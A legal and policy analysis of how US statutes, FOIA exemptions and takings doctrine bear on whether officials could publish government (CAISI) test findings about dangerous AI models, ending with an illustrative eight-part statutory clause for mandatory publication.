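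After the Firestone tire failures of 2000, Congress required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries and other warning signs. It barred the agency from disclosing the data under the defect provision unless the Secretary decided that disclosure would help with recalls. Tire makers argued that without such a decision, all of the data was exempt from FOIA. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in a case brought by Public Citizen. It held that the restriction applied only to disclosure under the defect provision and that FOIA's ordinary duty to disclose still applied.

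NHTSA doesn't always publish information when the law might allow it. The agency collected Tesla's crash narratives under the vehicle safety law, so the Secretary could have considered using the override to release them. Instead, the agency argued in court that the narratives were confidential.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has a similar power under 49 U.S.C. 1114. It may publicly disclose information related to a trade secret "to protect health and safety". The board must first notify the company and let it comment, in writing or in a closed session, unless the delay would be dangerous. The statute also requires the NTSB to disclose in a way designed to preserve confidentiality. That is hard in a public warning, so the requirement probably means revealing no more than the warning needs. No well-known dispute has tested how far the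 power goes, and the board can usually explain why a part failed without publishing the manufacturer's drawings.

The same statute bars the NTSB from disclosing volunteered safety information if the information isn't directly related to an accident investigation and the board finds that disclosure would discourage others from volunteering information. Almost everything in CAISI's test file depends on voluntary access, and CAISI tests models before any accident. Under a rule like this, most of the file could stay secret.

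Some safety statutes make publication harder. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act adds restrictions on what the Consumer Product Safety Commission may publish about a manufacturer's goods. The law governing NIST's investigations of building failures lets NIST's director withhold information if she finds that disclosure "might jeopardize public safety". The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists both statutes. Congress has not given NIST's director a matching power to publish a developer's secrets for the sake of public safety.

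### Disclosure in the national interest

Two more laws have provisions, both administered by the Commerce Department, that let officials release companies' secrets in the national interest without having to find that a product is dangerous.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers over industry for national defense, lets him make companies answer questions (section 705, 50 U.S.C. 4555). Under section 705(d), officials may not disclose an answer that the President deems confidential, or for which the company has requested confidentiality, unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". For industrial surveys, the President has delegated that decision to the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. Under the regulation in CustomsMobile's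 *Confidential information*, BIS treats every survey answer as confidential. Neither the statute nor that regulation requires officials to notify the company before publishing.

The standard is broader than it sounds, because the Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure. A warning that a model can break into hospital networks might well meet it. But the official must find that keeping the secret would harm national defense, and finding only that publication would be useful might not be enough.

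Commerce has sometimes avoided using section 705. During the 2021 chip shortage, it asked semiconductor makers and their customers to describe their inventories and supply problems voluntarily. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that she might compel them to answer if they didn't respond. More than 150 did, and in January 2022 the department published aggregate results, including a fall in the median customer's inventory from 40 days' supply to less than five. The aggregate figures showed the public how severe the shortage was, so officials had little reason to override any company's secrecy claim.

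The export control rule, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), covers information that officials obtain in connection with a license or other authorization, a reporting requirement, an enforcement activity, or "other operations" under the export control law. U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires officials to withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The rule does not require officials to notify the company. The next section of the Code also exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which developers would normally rely on in a reverse-FOIA suit. A company could still argue that the Secretary had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded his powers, but those claims are much harder to win.

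The best-documented decisions are refusals to disclose. In *Lessner* (1987), decided under an earlier export law, a requester sought the identities of companies that held export licenses. According to the opinion on Justia, an under secretary decided that disclosure would not be in the public interest, and the Commerce Department added that the names could reveal competitively significant facts. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (D.C. Cir. 2003), the Wisconsin Project sought export licensing records after the earlier law had lapsed. The court let the department withhold them because the President had used emergency powers to keep the export rules, including their confidentiality provision, in force.

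The export rule gives Congress easier access than FOIA does. The department must give this information to a committee with jurisdiction over the subject if the committee's chair or senior minority member requests it. The committee may release information a company submitted in confidence only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

A determination under either law probably also satisfies the Trade Secrets Act, because both laws cover company information and provide for its release in stated circumstances. But neither overrides the Act by name, as the pesticide law does, so an official would have to rely on what Congress implied.

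The chemical weapons treaty law is stronger than section 705(d) and the export rule. It requires that the government "shall disclose" information in the national interest (OpenJurist, *22 USC 6744*). Under the other two, a finding removes the ban on publishing but does not clearly oblige anyone to publish.

### Whether these powers already reach AI tests

Officials have used the Defense Production Act to collect AI test results at least once. In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that it had invoked the Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report information, especially safety test results, to the Commerce Department. BIS conducted a pilot survey that year. If the department still holds the answers, the Under Secretary could publish them after making the finding that section 705(d) requires. The answers would be mostly of historical interest, because they describe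 models that developers have long since replaced.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Every quarter, developers would have had to notify BIS of any plan to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions about the model's performance in red-team tests (deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous behavior), the measures taken to make it safe, and the security of its weights. The rule would also have covered owners of very large computing clusters.

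BIS never finalized the proposed rule, which rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, revoked by President Trump in January 2025. The rule would have covered the developer's own scores (item b in the test file). It would not have required developers to let CAISI test their models, but it might have covered CAISI's scores (c) indirectly. Because CAISI gives developers feedback, a developer might have had to include the government's results when it described its red-team testing. BIS could then have published that description if there was a national defense finding.

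Section 705 is in force for now. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list it among the few sections exempt from the Act's expiry date. The stopgap funding law that the President signed on September 2, 2026, kept the Act in force, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Bill text from August, in Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set December 11 as the new expiry date. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031. It passed committee 41–0 in April but had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If the Act lapses, officials will lose the power to demand new answers, but it is less clear whether they could still publish the answers they already have.

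The Commerce Department applied the export control law to AI models in June 2026. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department terminated the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

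The directive restricted access to the models and did not require publication, but it meant that the export rule could cover information about them. If Anthropic sent the department test results or descriptions of its safeguards to get the exemption, it submitted them in connection with a license "or other authorization". Officials must keep them secret unless the Secretary finds that publishing them serves the national interest. He could still make that finding and publish them, even though the directive has ended.

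A court might decide that the export control law never applied. Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over such access. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's authority. If the department had no power over the models, Anthropic could argue that officials did not obtain its information under the export law, and that the national interest exception therefore doesn't cover that information.

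The export rule applies less well to the scores CAISI measured, because CAISI obtains its results under voluntary agreements and NIST's general powers, not under the export law. Sending the developer an export directive later doesn't change that. The Secretary of Commerce oversees both CAISI and BIS, but his power to publish information depends on how officials obtained it.

The government's best counterargument applies if BIS asks CAISI for its scores while deciding whether a model needs a license. BIS would then hold information "obtained in connection with" an export control operation, and the Secretary could claim the power to publish that copy. The developer would reply that it had agreed to a safety test, not an export review, and that the government shouldn't escape its promises by passing the scores between two offices of the same department. The statutory text favors the government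 because it doesn't require the information to come from the company. The developer might still have a contract claim if its access agreement was binding and limited how officials could use the results.

BIS could also run or commission its own test as part of a licensing decision. That would be a clearer case, because officials would have obtained the score through an export control operation from the start.

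Either approach would make it much harder to get the results made public. A score that CAISI measured under an ordinary access agreement is probably outside Exemption 4, and FOIA may require its release. If the export rule covered the same score, the Secretary could choose to publish it, as with any other result, but everyone else would have to withhold it until then. Officials would not have to show that disclosure would harm anyone. An employee who revealed the score would also have a weaker claim to whistleblower protection, because the export statute forbids disclosure much more specifically than the Trade Secrets Act does.

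The table compares the clauses. The two for chemicals are separate because they protect different things.

| Law | What officials may or must release | What stays secret | Who decides | Notice to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, 7 U.S.C. 136h | Test results and effects of registered products | Manufacturing processes and inert ingredients, unless the risk requires release | Congress for test results; the EPA for the rest | 30 days in a dispute or for a risk-based release; at least 10 if a health risk is imminent |
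| Chemical studies, 15 U.S.C. 2613(b) | Health and safety studies, including some from before sale | Processes, revealing formulas and proportions of mixtures | Congress | Normally 30 days if the EPA rejects a claim |
| Air emissions, 42 U.S.C. 7414(c) | Emission data | Other trade secret methods and processes | Congress; the EPA defines the term | None in the clause |
| Chemical risks, 15 U.S.C. 2613(d)(3) | Any protected information needed to prevent an unreasonable risk | Whatever the risk doesn't require the EPA to release | EPA Administrator | 15 days; none if harm is imminent and substantial |
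| Vehicles, 49 U.S.C. 30167 | Information needed for safety or recalls | Other trade secrets | Secretary of Transportation | Under agency regulations |
| Transport accidents, 49 U.S.C. 1114 | Trade secret information needed to protect health and safety | Other trade secrets and some volunteered safety information | NTSB | Notice and a chance to comment, unless delay is dangerous |
| Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4555(d) | Answers obtained under section 705 | Confidential answers, until an official makes the finding | President; an Under Secretary for BIS surveys | None in the clause |
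| Export controls, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) | Information obtained through export control operations | All of it, until the Secretary makes the finding | Secretary of Commerce | None in the clause |

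## Whether the government must pay for disclosing a trade secret

Even if an override clause protects the official who publishes a company's secret, the government may still owe the company money. Under the Fifth Amendment, private property may not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". The government may therefore take property against the owner's wishes, such as a farm that a state needs to build a road, but it has to pay.

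Cases are harder when the government leaves the owner in possession but reduces the property's value. Courts then usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much value the owner lost, whether the owner invested while reasonably expecting different treatment, and the character of the government's action.

### The pesticide data

The leading case on trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it filed to register its pesticides. The 1978 amendments to the federal pesticide law opened most of these data to the public. They also let the EPA rely on the data when a rival applied to register a product, in some cases only if the rival offered to pay. A trial judge held both provisions unconstitutional and barred the EPA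 from using them.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, first asked whether the data were property. That depended on state law, and Missouri treated trade secrets as property. A company can sell a secret or put it in a trust, as it can with land. The EPA argued that the federal pesticide law had displaced any rights Missouri gave. Blackmun answered that if Congress could displace state property law this way, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality". So Congress couldn't avoid paying AI developers just by declaring that their secrets are not property.

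He decided most of the case on Monsanto's expectations, which depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data:

- *Before October 22, 1972,* the pesticide law did not address the disclosure of safety data. The Trade Secrets Act did apply, but Blackmun held that it "is not a guarantee of confidentiality". The public had long worried about pesticides and the government had long regulated them, so Monsanto should have foreseen that officials might one day favor disclosure. Releasing these data was not a taking.
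- *From October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978,* a company could mark its data as trade secrets, and the law barred the EPA from disclosing data that the agency agreed were secret. Monsanto had an explicit guarantee from the government, so releasing these data could be a taking.
- *After September 30, 1978,* companies knew from the statute that the EPA could release their safety data. A company that submitted data anyway, in exchange for the right to sell its product, had accepted the terms. Releasing these data was not a taking.

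Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on the earliest data. She thought the Trade Secrets Act, with its criminal penalties, gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 provision did. None of the other seven participating justices agreed. An AI developer without a written promise would rely mainly on the same Act.

The Court also held that the trial judge should not have blocked the EPA, because the Constitution doesn't require payment in advance and the Tucker Act lets owners sue the United States for compensation afterwards. So if Congress authorizes a disclosure, a developer can't stop it by calling it a taking. An injunction in a reverse-FOIA suit rests instead on the argument that no law authorized the release. An override clause would remove that argument and leave the developer with, at most, a claim for money.

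### Tobacco ingredients in Massachusetts

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand, listed by relative amount. The state could publish the lists whenever disclosure "could reduce risks to public health". The companies sued, and a trial judge ruled for them. A divided panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed, but the full court reheard the case and sided with the companies in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002).

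The two judges in the majority disagreed about why disclosure was a taking. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2004), Judge Juan Torruella applied the three *Penn Central* factors, as did the dissenter, Judge Kermit Lipez, while Judge Bruce Selya thought a single factor was enough. Selya reasoned that publishing a secret destroys it completely, and that a total loss is a taking without any weighing of factors.

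According to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*, the court found the health gains speculative and the harm from losing the secrets enormous. It also held that Massachusetts had given the companies no substantial benefit in return, since they were already free to sell a legal product. That is hard to reconcile with *Monsanto*, where the right to sell pesticides was the benefit.

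*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) identifies *Philip Morris v. Reilly* as the only case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. Musser attributes this to the statute's lack of any procedure for paying the companies. A federal AI statute would be less vulnerable because the Tucker Act already provides a way to claim payment from the United States. The secrets are also different, since a rival can copy a cigarette recipe, whereas a finding that a model is dangerous is closer to Monsanto's safety data.

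### Whether permission to sell is a benefit

Later Supreme Court cases gave companies new arguments against the exchange in *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government required raisin growers to hand over 47 percent of their crop and described the right to sell the rest as a benefit. The Court held that this was not a voluntary exchange like the one in *Monsanto*. A company can argue that selling software is as ordinary as selling raisins, so the government can't demand a trade secret in return for permission to sell it.

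In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a California rule requiring farms to admit union organizers was a taking because it took away the farms' right to keep people out. The Court did not need to weigh the *Penn Central* factors. Blackmun had written that the right to exclude others is "central to the very definition" of a trade secret. A developer could therefore argue that publishing a secret is always a taking, as Selya had thought.

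The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit addressed arguments of this kind in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to explain large price increases, and the state may publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had claimed trade secrecy more than 10,500 times, and the state had never overridden a claim. Their trade association, PhRMA, argued that every time the state published a trade secret under this rule, it would be a taking.

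Judge Lucy Koh rejected that view. She reasoned that a taking is automatic only when the government physically acquires property or, at most, when the owner loses all of its value, and that publishing part of a secret may leave much of its value intact. She found the case "much closer to" *Monsanto* than to *Horne*, because drug makers choose to sell in a heavily regulated market. *Horne* had also distinguished laws that allow companies to sell hazardous substances only if they disclose the hazards. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on the free speech issue, agreed that the takings claim failed, but on the narrower ground that Oregon's trade secret law had long allowed disclosure in the public interest.

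PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. xAI, one of CAISI's five partners, supported PhRMA in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), warning that states could use the same reasoning to obtain AI training data or Coca-Cola's formula. In June the justices asked for the federal government's views (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026). If they take the case, they could narrow *Monsanto* or confirm it.

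Courts have also been slow to accept that commercial pressure makes a choice involuntary. In September 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld Medicare's drug price negotiations because companies can leave the program, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Bristol Myers Squibb Co. v. Becerra; Janssen v. Becerra* (2025). The foundation had supported the companies, one of which feared liability of up to $1 billion a day. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Denies Cert to Pharma Industry Challenges to IRA's Negotiation Program* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the drug makers' challenges in May 2026. Declining to hear a case doesn't endorse the lower court's ruling.

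### Past, voluntary and compulsory tests

If Congress passed a law next year letting CAISI publish what it learns about dangerous models, whether the government owed a developer compensation would depend partly on how and when CAISI got the information.

The risk of having to pay compensation is greatest for results from tests that CAISI has already run. If an access agreement promised secrecy, the developer's position would resemble Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. The closest match would be information that a developer supplied under a CRADA, because the statute governing CRADAs expressly forbids disclosing it. For results that CAISI itself produced under a CRADA, the developer had a guarantee of secrecy only if CAISI had promised to use its optional power to protect them.

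A promise in a non-binding memorandum is harder to assess. The developer would argue that the Court in *Monsanto* based its decision on reasonable expectations, not enforceable contracts. The government would answer that Monsanto's guarantee came from Congress. If the government made no promise, the Trade Secrets Act would not supply one, although the developer could point out that AI, unlike pesticides, has no long history of regulation.

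The government would be least likely to owe compensation for publishing results from voluntary tests that begin after the new law. A developer that reads the law and still lends CAISI its model has accepted the possibility of publication, as Monsanto did after 1978. In one respect the government's case would be stronger than it was in *Monsanto*, because a developer that refused could still sell its model, while a pesticide maker that withheld its data couldn't sell its product. The objection from *Horne* is weak when a developer loses nothing by refusing.

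The developer's argument would be stronger if officials punished refusal, for instance by restricting a model's release, because the developer could then argue that the test was not really voluntary. The Medicare ruling would give the government only limited help, because Medicare is a public program that pays for drugs, while AI developers sell mostly to private customers.

*Monsanto* and *Philip Morris* reached different results on whether the government can make a company give up trade secrets, without compensation, as a condition of selling its product. Compulsory tests raise the same question. If Congress made testing a condition of selling a model, the government would rely on the passage in *Horne* about hazardous substances, which fits a test for cyberattack or weapons abilities fairly well. The developer would answer that companies have sold AI models for years without a license.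 Musser reports that legal scholars disagree. Some think the government owes nothing if it never promised secrecy, while others think it can't make companies give up a constitutional right in return for a license.

A law that required tests of models a company used only internally would be even riskier, because the company would not get permission to sell in exchange. A law that covered older models would also be riskier. California's law on disclosing training data applies to models released before its enactment, which could strengthen a takings claim, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

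The government might have other defenses. Musser notes that it can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and that states have traditionally had more freedom to limit property rights when protecting public health. Courts have not decided whether either principle covers the results of AI tests.

### Whether a capability finding is property

The government must pay only if it has taken something the developer owns. State law defines trade secrets for this purpose, and its definition can be broader than the one the D.C. Circuit uses under FOIA. Missouri used the older, broader definition, and the EPA conceded that much of Monsanto's safety data contained or related to such secrets. A developer's in-house scores (item b in the test file) could therefore be property even though they are probably not trade secrets under FOIA. The weights and design details (item a) are almost certainly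 property.

The developer has a much weaker claim to the scores CAISI measured (c) and to the danger finding (e). Blackmun wrote that the extent of the right depends on how far the owner protects the secret from disclosure, and a developer can't have protected a result that didn't exist until CAISI ran the test. The developer could argue that the secret is the model itself and that the finding reveals part of it, but most of the model's value lies in the weights and the training method, which the finding doesn't reveal.

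Courts also expect a company to identify its secret. In March 2026 a federal judge denied xAI's request to block California's training-data law. The judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI's appeal was still pending in July, according to the Open Markets Institute (2026), which supports the law. A developer that complained only that CAISI had revealed "proprietary capabilities" might fail for the same reason.

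Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act may protect a finding that isn't the developer's property, and Congress could lift those protections without paying anyone.

### What the developer would have lost

Even if the finding were property, the developer might recover very little. Blackmun wrote in a footnote that a trade secret's owner loses the advantage that made the secret valuable when a rival uses the disclosed data to improve its own product. But if sales fall because the public learns that the product has harmful side effects, the decline in profits comes from the product being worth less to customers, and it "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret".

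Suppose CAISI publishes the danger finding with an appendix that mistakenly reveals how the developer trained the model to find software flaws. Hospitals and banks cancel orders worth $90 million in profit because of the finding. A rival copies the training method and takes business worth another $30 million. Under the footnote, the developer could claim for the $30 million but not the $90 million. If CAISI had published the finding alone, the claim might be worth almost nothing, even though the developer would still lose the $90 million.

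The developer's best reply is that rivals learn even from the sentence that a model can reach this level of skill, and they may move staff and computing power to catch up. A court would then have to value the lost head start. It could estimate what a rival would have paid to learn the fact early, which is probably not much if the launch is close, because rivals could soon test the model themselves. In the earlier timetable, CAISI published 12 days before the launch, so the secret had at most a few weeks of value left. A finding about a model that the developer planned to keep internal for a year could be worth considerably more.

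The two kinds of loss would be hard to separate in practice. A hospital that cancels its order may buy from a rival, and the rival may quote CAISI's finding in its advertising. The rival then gains sales without using the secret to build anything. Under Blackmun's reasoning, the lost sales still result from customers learning about the danger, so the government wouldn't have to pay for them.

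## What an override for AI test results would have to say

Congress could probably let CAISI publish danger findings from future voluntary tests without owing developers much, but it has not passed such a law. Recent AI statutes and bills mostly make developers publish information about their own models. Several also restrict what the public can get from officials.

### State laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a large developer releases one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The developer may redact text to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe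 and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that CAISI had tested the model, without saying what CAISI found.

The law gives the public less access to what developers tell the state. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but must first consider the risk to the developer's trade secrets. If California sent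 CAISI such a report, Exemption 4 could still apply, because FOIA counts a state government as a "person".

New York's RAISE Act lets developers redact their published reports on much the same grounds. Amendments signed in March 2026 added reporting duties and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to handle the reports, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). New York's public records law exempts company information if its release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company, so the state still uses a test like the one the Supreme Court rejected in *Argus Leader*. But the exemption also covers information an agency "derived from" what a company gave it, which could make a state official's own analysis easier to withhold than a federal official's.

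Both states now require companies to publish more, but California has also narrowed what the public can request from officials. Neither law sets up government testing, and a state law couldn't authorize a federal official to publish anything.

### Federal bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced that September by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is the strictest testing bill and would keep results the most secret. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, to hand over code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

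The bill calls for "standardized and classified testing". The department would give each developer a formal report on its results, and give Congress a yearly plan for regulation that summarized the outcomes. The bill doesn't mention trade secrets or publication, so the Trade Secrets Act would apply in full. Congress would therefore learn more, but the public would probably get less than CAISI could release today.

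Other bills would give CAISI a permanent basis in statute. In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved one sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would authorize $20 million a year for the center through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill by Todd Young, cosponsored by Maria Cantwell, would also codify the center and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Writing CAISI into law would expand what it may publish only if the statute also authorized publication, or authorized regulations on the subject.

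Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined codification with disclosure rules in their draft Great American AI Act. The rules applied to developers and let them redact trade secrets, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours of its release.

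In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers to publish the results of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, and to send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of anything they redact. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private organization to assess, at least every six months, how well they control catastrophic risks. They would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days. The department could review a redaction that it or a state attorney general considered too broad.

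This would lead developers to publish more, but using private assessors would make it harder to get the same information from the government. Exemption 4 probably doesn't cover a finding of danger by CAISI's own staff. But a private assessor is a "person" under FOIA, so if one reached the same conclusion and sent it to the Commerce Department in confidence, the exemption and the criminal ban on disclosure would probably both apply.

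The bill goes further and exempts the assessment reports from FOIA directly. This exemption may not work, because FOIA requires any newer secrecy law to cite Exemption 3 specifically, and the bill cites only FOIA as a whole. In 2020 two federal appeals courts disagreed about a gun-tracing data law with the same defect. The Ninth Circuit enforced the citation rule, and the Second Circuit held that Congress could depart from it. The bill also lets state attorneys general receive the reports but doesn't specify whether state public records laws would apply to their copies.

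One part of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to an override because it would require officials to publish findings of danger about named models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would have to publish each final order, with the facts and reasons behind it. But the Secretary could redact trade secrets and anything else necessary "to comply with Federal or State law". The Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures that another law authorizes, and this bill would authorize only what other laws allow, so again neither statute would override the other.

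The duty to publish also starts late, because the Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which the bill doesn't require him to publish. If he served one on March 12, 2027, and the developer asked for a hearing, the final order could come as late as April 26. If he let the provisional order lapse, he would never have to publish it, although congressional committees would receive a copy within three days. The rule wouldn't cover a danger finding that led to no order.

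*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three newer proposals were before Congress by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Both it and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private verification organizations. Unless the bills provide otherwise, the SAFE AI Act evaluators' findings would be easier to obtain under FOIA than the private organizations' findings, because federal staff would produce them. All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

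Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, that they learn while enforcing the act. Under the same article, these duties do not affect officials' rights and obligations concerning "the dissemination of warnings". No American bill described here has a similar provision for the government's own test results.

### An illustrative clause

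The eight-part clause below shows what Congress would need to decide if it wanted CAISI to publish its most serious findings. It assumes that testing stays voluntary.

> 1. A "covered finding" is a federal agency's written conclusion that an AI model can substantially help someone attack critical infrastructure or make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, or that it can escape its developer's control. The conclusion must rest at least partly on a test the agency ran or commissioned. The finding includes the model's overall scores on that test and the names of the model and its developer.

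This definition depends on what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act instead defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. CAISI can measure whether a model breaks into a test network, but it could only estimate the chance of harm on that scale, and a developer could dispute the estimate for months. The definition also sets no minimum for computing power, because a model trained with little of it may be dangerous too. It covers commissioned tests to avoid the argument that a contractor's results came from a "person".

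*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) recommended that Congress protect trade secrets and require public reporting "at an appropriate level of abstraction". Publishing a conclusion with overall scores is one way to do this. The names are necessary because the finding would otherwise be only a general warning.

> 2. Within five working days of finishing a test, the agency shall decide in writing whether the results support a covered finding. It shall publish each covered finding within ten working days of that decision, and state which safeguards were off during the test.

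A clause saying that officials "may" publish findings would lift the legal ban but leave them free to withhold every finding, as they reportedly did for policy reasons in June 2026. A duty to publish prevents that. It also helps CAISI maintain its relationships with developers, who can't blame it for following an order from Congress. But if the duty applied only after a finding was written, officials would have a reason not to write one, so the clause also sets a deadline for deciding whether to make a finding. If CAISI missed either deadline, a court could order it to act under the Administrative Procedure Act.

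The statement about safeguards addresses Judge Croake's concern that buyers would misread the hearing-aid scores. A hospital should know whether the finding describes a version it can't buy.

> 3. 18 U.S.C. 1905, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) and any other law protecting commercial information do not apply to publication under this section, or to a covered finding after the publication deadline. After that deadline, no agency may withhold the finding under 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(4), or rely on any of those laws to withhold it under 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3).

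The first citation is to the Trade Secrets Act. A clear duty to publish would probably satisfy the Act's exception for disclosures "authorized by law", but citing the Act would remove any doubt for an official who risks prosecution. The second citation, to the CRADA statute, matters more because that statute's ban has no such exception. The third, to the export control rule, would stop officials from making a score secret by sending it to the Commerce Department's export office. The last sentence deals with Exemptions 4 and 3 so that a requester could obtain test findings that CAISI had failed to publish.

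Part 3 would also help a tester who told a reporter about a finding after the deadline. None of the named laws would then prohibit the disclosure, and the whistleblower statute would be more likely to protect her job.

> 4. The agency shall remove from the published text any model weights, design and training methods, test questions, the developer's own unpublished results, customers' names, and details that would substantially help someone misuse the model. The agency may not remove the conclusion, and shall describe the kinds of detail it has removed.

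The FRONTIER Act lists "public safety" as a ground for redaction. An official could use that ground to remove the entire finding by arguing that criminals will look for any model CAISI calls dangerous. Part 4 allows the agency to remove a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards or the name of an unfixed software flaw, but not the fact that the model can break into hospital networks.

> 5. The agency shall send the developer the proposed text five working days before publication. The developer may identify excluded details and errors of fact, and may add a reply of up to 500 words. The agency may publish immediately, and notify the developer at the same time, if it determines in writing that delay would probably lead to serious harm.

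Under the earlier timetable, CAISI writes the finding on Friday, March 12. If the developer receives the text that day, its five working days end on March 19, and CAISI can publish on Monday, March 22, nine days before the launch. The latest date under part 2 is March 26. The emergency exception resembles one in the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary issue a provisional order without notice if he explains in writing why the risk is too urgent to give notice first.

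> 6. This section applies to tests that begin at least 60 days after its enactment, despite any earlier agreement. For tests that begin before then, the agency may publish a covered finding only with the developer's consent or after an emergency determination under part 5.

The 60 days give developers time to read the law and decide whether to keep lending models, which lowers the risk that the government will owe compensation. The government is usually not liable when a general law prevents it from performing a contract. But in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held it liable to savings institutions after Congress ended an accounting treatment that regulators had promised them. An AI developer could similarly claim that the law broke a promise in an existing, binding agreement, though it would have trouble proving damages if it lent CAISI a model after learning of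 the new rule. The risk is greater for an emergency publication about an older test, and Congress would have to decide that the warning was worth a possible payment.

> 7. No federal officer or employee may promise to delay, limit or withhold publication under this section. Any such promise is void.

Without the ban in part 7, each developer would ask for an exception, and CAISI would be tempted to grant it in exchange for early access to the model. The ban also covers informal assurances and the "nondisclosure requirements" in the June executive order. All developers would face the same terms, so none could bargain for less disclosure of its test results.

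> 8. Only the federal district court in Washington may hear a suit to stop publication. The suit delays publication only if the court finds that the text probably contains a detail excluded by part 4, and the court may order only the removal of that detail. This part does not limit constitutional claims or claims for money.

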